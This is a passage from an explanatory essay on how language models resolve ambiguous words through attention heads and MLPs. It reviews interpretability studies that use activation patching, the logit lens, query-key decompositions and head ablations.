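The two sets of heads then wrote different information into the residual stream, such as "plausible properties of things" for a match. A heatmap of either set could have a dark square at "banana", but it would indicate a match in one set and a mismatch in the other.

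For the question with "yellow", the researchers strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature in the input to these heads' queries. Attention to "banana" fell in the concordance heads and rose in the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head from either set could also flip the answer, and combining several heads strengthened the effect. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took more scaling than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Perhaps several heads each check a different aspect of a statement, so one clear mismatch is enough for a "No".

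The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", so they do not respond only to colours or fruit. In the sums, the relevant feature at "23" represented numbers separated by intervals of 5.

This is the strongest published support for the scoring reading. It shows that features for a word's meaning can raise or lower attention scores, and that changing them can change the model's answer. But "yellow" and "red" are different words from different questions, not two senses of one word active at the same position. The intervention also changed both features at once, so it does not show how much each one mattered.

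### Pumpkins and lists of fruit

The closest published case to an ambiguous word is "pumpkin", which can refer to a vegetable or a Halloween decoration. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, studied heads in Llama 3.2 1B without using an autoencoder. They split each head's combined query-key matrix by singular value decomposition, a standard technique that writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

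W_Q W_Kᵀ = λ₁q₁ᵀk₁ + λ₂q₂ᵀk₂ + …

Each direction q on the receiving side pairs with one direction k on the source side, and λ sets how much the pair can add to the attention score. This method gives far fewer pairs than an autoencoder does, but one direction may combine several meanings.

In one head in layer 11, the second pair links words for festivals with words for months, holidays and seasonal events. Through this pair, the head attends from a later "pumpkin" to "Halloween". Cho and colleagues interpret this as shifting the meaning of "pumpkin" from the ordinary vegetable towards the Halloween kind. When they set λ₂ to zero, the attention score dropped, as they expected.

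An automated system wrote the labels for these directions, and the labels predicted new examples almost perfectly. Cho and colleagues caution that such systems can produce plausible labels even for random directions, so the effect of removing the pair is better evidence. However, that test measured only attention, so it doesn't show whether the model went on to treat the pumpkin as a decoration. The two uses of "pumpkin" are also closely related, unlike the planet and the chocolate bar. The head isn't dedicated to holidays either, since other directions in it concern locations.

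Evidence from a larger model comes from Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B lists of items from several categories, followed by a request for one category, such as fruits. They chose heads that attended mainly to the right items and compared how queries and keys varied together in two cases:

ΔC = average of qᵀk for items in the category − average of qᵀk for other items

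Here q and k are row vectors, so qᵀk is a table of products rather than a single score. For fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries, each difference reduced to one direction in the queries and one in the keys. When Lee and colleagues swapped these category components between the keys of two items, attention moved from the right item to the wrong one, for example from a fruit to an animal. Swapping random components of the same size had much less effect.

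Some attention stayed on the original item, so the heads also respond to something the method did not capture. The method can find only features that researchers already know to look for. That would not be a problem for "Mars", because planet and food are obvious categories to look for. The experiment shows that a word's category can influence attention, but the items did not need disambiguating.

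### Scores and the softmax

Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores, so a feature can add a lot to a score without changing where the head attends. If the planet feature in the invented example added 2.5 to the scores of all four words, instead of only to the score of "rover", removing it would leave every weight unchanged. The planet feature would still be at the top of a list of feature pairs for "rover".

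Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method can calculate the pairs for every position, including negative contributions, but a person has to search through them to find out why a head did not attend elsewhere.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, address the problem by measuring effects on the weight itself. They divide the vectors into small signals, each the output of one earlier component along one direction. They then remove the most influential signals one by one, recalculating the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. A signal that raises every word's score equally no longer counts as a cause.

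On a name-prediction task, Franco and colleagues' previous method found an average of 7,086 connections per prompt in Gemma 2 2B, and their new one found 215. Part of the reduction comes from defining the signals more precisely, not from including the softmax. They could also give a short description that passed a statistical test to 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia 160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. Knowing which signals cause a weight is therefore not always enough to say what they mean.

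Competition between words can also produce effects that are hard to notice in examples. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, found a feature in GPT-2 small that normally activates at the end of a web address, when "com" attends to an earlier "://". If "twitter" appears in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and weakens the feature. The examples that activate the feature most strongly are unlikely to contain such a distractor, so someone reading them could easily miss the rule. Friedman and colleagues confirmed the effect for first-layer features by adding distractors to the beginning of texts, and adding more copies of a distractor weakened the features further.

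Every method that uses autoencoders also depends on how well the features describe the vectors. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues found that heads attended to the right option because of a "correct answer" feature at that position. They could not fully trace how the model computed that feature, because too much of the relevant information was in the part the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

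### Judging a head from a few examples

Even a correct explanation of one dark square may not describe what the head does in other texts. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) introduced a tool for examining a head across a large body of text, and used it on several heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had previously studied one of these heads because it helped the model track line length by attending from one line break to an earlier one. They found that this head also does two unrelated things, connecting the pieces of long words, such as "ability" and "interpret", and connecting the two tokens that make up a year, such as "776" and "1".

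The feature pairs for individual years suggested a simple rule covering 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried every year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. They had not seen this limit in either the attention weights or the feature pairs.

Another head attended from "Madrid" to "Messi" and not to "Modrić", although Modrić, not Messi, played for Real Madrid. The researchers then wrote 185 sentences, each stating that five cities were in one country when one of them was not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. Countries and their own cities had somewhat similar vectors in the residual stream (an average cosine similarity of 0.17), but the head's query and key matrices made the similarity negative (−0.47). Someone who saw only the high attention weight between two place names would probably guess that the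 head links places that belong together.

The same head also attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a", with a weight of 0.87. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08, which is consistent with the head responding to a mismatch. Nobody could have identified the important feature at "a" from the word itself. Luger and colleagues still can't fully explain this head, because many of its examples fit the pattern poorly or don't involve places.

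A head can also respond too broadly. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) splits the weight matrices of a small 67-million-parameter model into simple components. One pair of components makes verbs such as "is" and "seems" attend to "it", which is useful for phrases like "it is". But the pair can also make a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Similarly, a head that matches planets with spacecraft might attend from "Mars" to any spacecraft in the text, even one unrelated to Mars.

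Bushnaq and colleagues also found that components often span several heads. Removing one query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head of that layer that normally attended to them. Explaining the attention at "Mars" may therefore require looking at a group of heads.

### A test on "Mars"

Nobody has published a decomposition of the attention from "Mars" to "rover", but existing methods could produce one. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes a public tool that lists the feature pairs that contribute to attention in Qwen3 1.7B. Researchers could also start with the heads that Rivière and Trott identified in Pythia.

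The scoring reading would gain strong support if the following results held across many sentences:

- Planet and spacecraft features raise the score of "rover" more than they raise the scores of the other words.
- Weakening the planet feature at "Mars", only in the score calculation, lowers the weight on "rover", while weakening an unrelated feature of similar strength does not.
- Strengthening the confectionery feature lowers the weight on "rover", or moves attention to a cue for the chocolate bar if the sentence contains one.

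The first two results would show that the planet sense influences attention, and the third would show that the senses compete. In "The astronaut unwrapped a Mars", for example, the planet feature might match "astronaut" while the confectionery feature matched "unwrapped". Because the weights sum to 1, a stronger match for one sense would leave less attention for the other sense's cue, even if neither feature directly suppressed the other.

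If removing both sense features left a head's weights unchanged, the reading would be wrong for that head, which might be responding only to grammar or distance. To rule out the reading for the whole model, every head that carries information from "rover" to "Mars", directly or indirectly, would have to show the same result. The test would be inconclusive if most of the score came from the part of the vectors that the features don't describe.

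## Where the chosen sense takes effect

An explanation of why "Mars" attends to "rover" covers only what happens at the position of "Mars". The model still has to use the chosen sense when it predicts a later word, such as "orbit" or "wrapper". Attention weights show little about this step, because a later word can give "Mars" the same weight whichever sense its vector contains. Researchers therefore compare the vectors, or replace them and see how the output changes.

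### Activation patching

In activation patching, researchers save a vector while the model processes one text and insert it while the model processes another. With "The rover reached Mars" and "The dentist banned Mars", the steps would be:

1. Run the model on the rover sentence and save the residual stream at "Mars" after, say, layer 6.
2. Run the model on the dentist sentence and replace the vector at "Mars" after layer 6 with the saved one.
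3. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the prediction with those from the two unaltered runs.

If "orbit" becomes more likely, the saved vector contained something that favours "orbit", and the later layers can use it. A classifier trained on the vectors could show only that they contain the information.

How to interpret the result depends on where the patch goes in and where the researchers read the prediction. Suppose they read it at "Mars" itself, so that it concerns the very next word. After the last layer, the model computes

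next-token probabilities = softmax(norm(xᵢ)W_U)

where xᵢ is the vector at that position, norm is the final normalisation and W_U is the output matrix. No other position enters the formula. Patching xᵢ after the last layer therefore gives exactly the prediction of the rover sentence. The same would happen with any two words, ambiguous or not, so this result says nothing about senses.

Suppose the sentence continues with "and its", and the researchers read the prediction at "its". A patch at "Mars" can affect that prediction only if a head in a later layer copies the information to a later position. A patch after the last layer therefore has no effect. If a patch at an earlier layer changes the prediction, heads were still copying information from "Mars" to later positions after that layer.

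*For What Reason?* (2026) found that the layers where patching affected Llama's answer depended on the position patched. Each sentence contained "so" or "yet", and the model had to choose between "able" and "unable". Patching the attention output at "so" or "yet" affected the answer in early to middle layers, while patching it at the last position affected the answer in later middle layers. Patching the whole vector at the last position flipped the answer from about layer 15 onwards.

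Patching can also produce situations that never arise in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives artificial examples in which an unusual vector activates a hidden pathway, yet the output is what the researchers' hypothesis predicts. A planet vector patched into a sentence about a dentist might do the same. A successful patch shows what the vector can do, which may differ from what it does in an ordinary sentence.

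### More similar vectors and more different predictions

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra followed ambiguous words through three left-to-right models: GPT-2 small (12 layers), Llama 3.2 3B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5 32B (64 layers). For each model, they used 156 to 167 sentence pairs with homonyms, such as "bear", and 86 to 94 pairs with words that have gained a newer, related meaning, such as "mouse".

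At every layer, they measured the cosine distance between the word's vectors in the two sentences. They also used the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to a vector from an intermediate layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist. This gives a provisional prediction of the next word. To compare two predictions P and Q, they used the KL divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P / Q)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and the divergence is 0 if the two predictions are identical. If "orbit" and "wrapper" were the only possible next tokens, with probabilities of 90% and 10% in one sentence and 10% and 90% in the other, the divergence would be 1.76.

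The table shows the results for homonyms. The GPT-2 figures are means and the others are medians. Some divergences in the larger models were infinite, so Scott and colleagues ranked them on a scale from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest).

| Model | Measure | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Distance between vectors | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| | Divergence of predictions | 2.08 | 10.70 | 16.45 |
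| Llama 3.2 3B | Distance between vectors | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| | Divergence of predictions (rank) | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Distance between vectors | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| | Divergence of predictions (rank) | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

In all three models, the two vectors differed most in the middle layers and became more similar in later layers, while the predictions kept diverging. Words with related meanings showed the same pattern.

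The two trends are compatible because cosine distance depends on every direction in a vector, while a prediction may depend on only a few. Suppose the vectors for "Mars" are (10, 1) in the planet sentence and (10, −1) in the candy sentence. Their cosine distance is 0.02. If the log-odds of "orbit" over "wrapper" are 5 times the second number, "orbit" gets a probability of 99.3% in the planet sentence and 0.7% in the candy sentence. With vectors of (1, 1) and (1, −1), the distance would be 1 and the probabilities would be the same. A shrinking distance in late layers therefore doesn't mean the model has stopped distinguishing the two senses.

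Scott and colleagues also ran an ablation in Llama, setting one layer's residual stream to zero. The distance between the vectors in later layers fell by about 4% to 14%, but the divergence of the predictions fell by at least 95%. In GPT-2 and Qwen, the two measures fell together. The researchers found no clear explanation for the difference.

However, the rise and fall in distance may have little to do with ambiguity. As a control, Scott and colleagues measured the distance between the vectors for "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", and did the same for similar pairs. In Llama, these distances were 0.113 in early layers, 0.223 in middle layers and 0.190 in late ones. They were much smaller than the distances for homonyms, but they also rose and then fell. The drop from the middle to the late layers was 15%, compared with 12% for homonyms.

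The control sentences also contain almost the same words in a different order, while the homonym sentences have little in common. Even an unambiguous word such as "pork" might have distant vectors in two unrelated sentences, so the larger distances for homonyms may not come entirely from their senses.

Predictions for two different sentences should also diverge somewhat more in later layers even if neither sentence contains an ambiguous word. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the provisional predictions in early layers tend to be frequent words, and that later layers replace them with words that fit the context. The predictions for the two sentences would therefore start out similar and end up different.

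### Swapping one "bank" for another

Scott and colleagues then used activation patching to test whether the late vectors still determine the output. They moved the vector at the ambiguous word from one sentence to the other and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the sentence the vector came from. The ranges cover swaps in both directions and 66 to 86 pairs of homonym sentences per model.

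| Patched layers | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 34% | 28–34% | 23–24% |
| Middle | 77–79% | 73–78% | 66–69% |
| Late | 96–97% | 95–96% | 95% |

The researchers concluded that the late vectors cause the difference in predictions, even though those vectors look more alike. But a late patch has to change the prediction at the patched position. The paper doesn't specify where the researchers read the prediction, but it was almost certainly at that position, because a patch in the last few layers would have had almost no effect at any later word. The 95% to 97% result therefore follows mostly from how a transformer computes its output.

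The pair they use to explain the method, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", has a different problem. The cue comes after "bank", so a left-to-right model has identical vectors at "bank" in both sentences, and swapping them would change nothing. The list for the patching experiment has a better pair, "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". The list for the distance measurements includes "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", whose vectors at "pen" must also be identical. A few such pairs would lower the average distances slightly but could not produce the rise and fall.

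Many of the pairs also differ in part of speech. "Book" is a noun in "Please read my book about science" and a verb in "Please help me book a flight". Nouns and verbs usually have different words after them, so swapping the vectors could change the prediction because of the part of speech alone. Because Scott and colleagues kept only pairs whose predictions already differed strongly, the size of the effect may not generalize to other ambiguous words.

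The results for the middle layers are more informative because, after a patch there, the remaining layers can still attend to the earlier words of the original sentence and could in principle restore the original prediction. They mostly did not, since 66% to 79% of the top ten tokens matched the other sentence. By the middle layers, the vector at an ambiguous word therefore seems to contain most of what determines the next word. It is unclear how much of that is the word's sense and how much is grammar.

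### Reading "bank" too early

A model can identify the right sense of a word and still answer using the wrong one. In September 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini agreed that there would be water at the bank where a man was going fishing, then answered yes when asked whether he could use an ATM "at this bank". *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) explains such errors as a race between two processes. One carries information from the cue to "bank", and the other carries it from "bank" to the words of the question. If the second gets ahead of the first, the question picks up the wrong sense.

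A head in layer 10 at the question mark can read from "bank" only what the first nine layers have written there. If the information about fishing does not reach "bank" until layer 15, that head cannot read it there, even though "bank" comes before the question mark in the text.

Lepori and colleagues tested this mainly on Gemma 2 9B, with short prompts. In one, a person with a fishing rod sees a bank, and the model has to say whether the bank is a geographical feature. Each prompt was repeated with the opposite question, here whether the bank is a financial institution. The model had to answer both correctly, so guessing would score 25%. The prompts covered the 20 nouns that Loureiro and colleagues had used. The model did extremely well on the plain prompts, but its accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers added three unrelated Wikipedia sentences around the cue. They used this harder version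 for their experiments because accuracy could either rise or fall.

They first looked for the point after which it is too late to change the answer. They zeroed all attention to the cue, five layers at a time, and rescaled the remaining weights. This lowered accuracy, while blocking attention to the unrelated sentences raised it. Both interventions worked only in about the first half of the model. This is consistent with the logit lens results at the final question mark, which distinguished successful answers from failures only from about layer 20. Changes to the vector at "bank" after that point hardly affect the answer.

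To find out which sense a vector contained, they put it in place of the Xs in the prompt "Tell me about X X X" and let the model describe the word. The table gives two of their examples.

| Word and intended sense | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bow", a ribbon | A bow and arrow | A bow and arrow | A decorative knot |
| "Spring", a source of water | The Spring software framework | The season | A natural source of water |

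Here the right sense replaces a default one, which is close to what people imagine when they say that senses compete. But each description names only one sense, so it doesn't show whether the model suppressed the default or added stronger evidence for the other sense. When the prompt included the unrelated sentences, correct descriptions appeared in later layers. For questions the model got wrong, they sometimes didn't appear at all.

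If timing is the problem, giving the question a better vector for "bank" earlier should help. Lepori and colleagues tried this in three ways:

- **Cross-patching:** they took the vector from a prompt without the unrelated sentences and inserted it at the same layer of the harder prompt.
- **Backpatching:** they took the vector from the second half of the model and inserted it at an earlier layer, using the same prompt.
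- **Frozen backpatching:** they did the same, but kept the vector fixed at every layer in between.

All three raised accuracy. Backpatching is the most revealing because it inserts only the model's own later vector at an earlier layer, with no information from another text. It raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. The frozen version did about as well, so the improvement did not come from processing the vector twice.

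To measure these gains, Lepori and colleagues tried 121 combinations of source and target layers for each pair of questions, and counted the pair as correct if any combination worked. No single combination raised accuracy by 30 points, although many gave a modest improvement. Adding random noise to the vector, with about 200 attempts per pair, helped far less. This suggests that the gains were not just luck, but the noise was only 1% or 5% of the size of the vector's entries, a much smaller change than swapping the vector.

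The effects of blocking attention and patching were similar in Llama 2 13B and Gemma 2 2B. They also appeared in questions about renamed capital cities and about the gender of people in various professions. In Gemma 2 2B, the chosen sense came too late to affect the answer from about layer 10 of 26.

When reading attention heatmaps, the order of the layers matters as well as the size of the weights. One heatmap might show a large weight from "bank" to "fishing", and another might show a large weight from the question to "bank". If the second heatmap comes from an earlier layer than the first, the model could still answer wrongly, because information from "bank" reached the question before information from "fishing" reached "bank".

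In a follow-up, *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) report a similar contradiction from Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025. The model advised a man with a fishing pole on what to wear at a river bank, then said he was highly likely to find an ATM there. They add that newer and more powerful models are much less prone to the error, but argue that the underlying limit is part of the architecture, because a sense that the model settles in layer 6 is unavailable to the first five layers at any later position.

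A model that reasons in writing can get around this. If it writes "he is at a river bank", the sense becomes part of the text, and even the first layer can use it at later positions. Mozer and colleagues consider this wasteful for something that people do automatically. They prefer architectures that feed information from late layers back to early ones.

### Copying the meaning or the spelling

A head that attends to "Mars" at the right time may still not copy the word's sense. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of heads that copy from earlier text. Token heads copy the exact next token, whereas concept heads copy the meaning of a whole word. When the next word to copy is "windowpane", which the model splits into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attend to "window" and concept heads attend to "ane", where the word is complete.

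In Llama 2 7B, disabling the concept heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at copying nonsense. Disabling the token heads damaged its copying of nonsense and left translation intact. With 32 token heads disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat, turning "my comments to his lines" into "my comments on his lines". Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B behaved similarly, but disabling token heads in Pythia 6.9B gave less clear results.

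Token heads and concept heads could both put a dark square at "Mars" in the row of a later word. A token head might be helping to repeat the name, which is the same for the planet and the chocolate bar. Translation would be a good test of whether concept heads carry a particular sense. The French for "bat" is "chauve-souris" for the animal and "batte" for the sports equipment, so patching the output of the right heads should change the translation.

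### A remembered fact against a false statement

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the clearest evidence of competition inside a language model, although its task has no ambiguous words. It tested models on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which a model can complete by copying "Google" from the prompt or recalling "Apple" from its training. The 10,000 prompts covered only facts that the model completed correctly without the false statement.

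GPT-2 small favoured the false answer in 96% of cases and the fact in 4%. Two heads, in layers 10 and 11, provided about 70% of all the support that attention heads gave to the fact. They attended mainly to "Google" and made it less likely, each lowering its logit by about 1.1 on average, rather than attending to "iPhone" and making "Apple" more likely. Disabling both heads reduced factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

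Ortu and colleagues then multiplied the attention weight from the last position to the false word by 5 in just these two heads. Factual answers rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia 6.9B, doing this in three heads raised them from 30% to 50%.

Changing just two of GPT-2's 33,264 attention weights for a prompt was enough to change the answer in nearly half the cases. But a heatmap of these weights can be misleading, because the heads that copied "Google" and the heads that suppressed it both attended mostly to "Google". A dark square there could count for or against that answer. Increasing the attention to "Google" in the suppressing heads made the model less likely to output it.

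The experiment supports the output reading of competition. The competitors were "Apple" and "Google", two possible next tokens, while "iPhone" had the same meaning in both cases. "Apple" did not appear in the prompt, so it could not receive any attention weight. The intervention also took no weight away from other words, because Ortu and colleagues changed the weights after the softmax and left the rest of the row as it was. A weight of 0.3 would have become 1.5, which no softmax can produce. The change strengthened the heads' suppression of "Google". Both logits reach about 15 in the last layer of GPT-2, and a shift of a few points can reverse their order.

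Competition between outputs could also result from a choice between senses. After "The rover reached Mars and entered its", some heads might raise the logit of "orbit" while others lower the logit of "wrapper". Finding such heads would show that the two words compete as outputs, but not that the planet and candy senses competed earlier, at "Mars".

The remembered fact was also a more common output when the true and false words were similar. Ortu and colleagues sorted the prompts by this similarity, and Pythia 6.9B gave the fact in almost 45% of cases in the most similar tenth. If this extends to ambiguous words, the outputs of closely related senses may be harder to separate than "orbit" and "wrapper".

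### What the MLPs add

No head could have copied "Apple" from the prompt, so the model must have added it from what it learned in training. Ortu and colleagues found that the first MLP added some of this information at the position of "iPhone". On average, it raised the fact's logit there from 0.38 to 0.74 in the false statement, and from 0.9 to 1.93 in the sentence that the model had to complete. They cite Geva and others (2023), who found that MLPs in early layers add related information to the vector of a sentence's subject. Attention in later layers then selects the relevant part and copies it to the last position.

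In "The rover reached Mars", an MLP might similarly add "red" or "orbit" to the vector at "Mars", although neither word is in the sentence. A heatmap would show how much information came from "rover", but not what the MLP added as a result.

MLPs can also combine pieces of information in a way that a single head's copying cannot, since what a head copies from "rover" does not depend on the word that receives it. To treat a spacecraft as evidence about Mars in particular, some part of the model has to respond to the combination. One neuron in an MLP could do so:

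activity = max(0, m + s − 1.5)

In an example with invented numbers, let m be 1 if the word is "Mars" and 0 otherwise, and let s be 1 if the vector contains information about a spacecraft and 0 otherwise. When both are 1, the neuron's activity is 0.5. When only one is 1, the sum is negative, so the activity is 0. The neuron could then add information about the planet only when the word is "Mars" and the vector contains information about a spacecraft.

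Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, studied ambiguity in MLPs by adding invented ambiguous words to recipes and simple children's stories. Each invented word replaced a pair of real ones. Some pairs were unrelated, such as "structure" and "marmalade", which became "structalade", and others were similar, such as "mango" and "papaya", which became "papango". They then trained small six-layer models from scratch on the altered texts. People can disagree about which sense of a real word is correct, but here the researchers knew which word they had replaced.

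The models separated the two meanings of invented words like "structalade" but kept a single general meaning for words like "papango". The entropy in their MLP layers, a measure of how spread out the values are, increased with the number of invented words. Ambiguity therefore has some effect in the MLPs, but the increase is weak evidence that the MLPs choose between senses, because entropy also rose for words like "papango", whose meanings the models did not separate.

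How much MLPs matter also depends on the task and the position. In *For What Reason?*, patching the MLP outputs had little effect on the choice between "able" and "unable". Ortu and colleagues found that attention contributed more than the MLPs to the choice between "Apple" and "Google" at the last position. Neither result rules out a large role for MLPs at the ambiguous word. To test for one, researchers would need to patch only the MLP outputs at "Mars", in sentences where the cue comes first, and check whether a later prediction changes from "wrapper" to "orbit".
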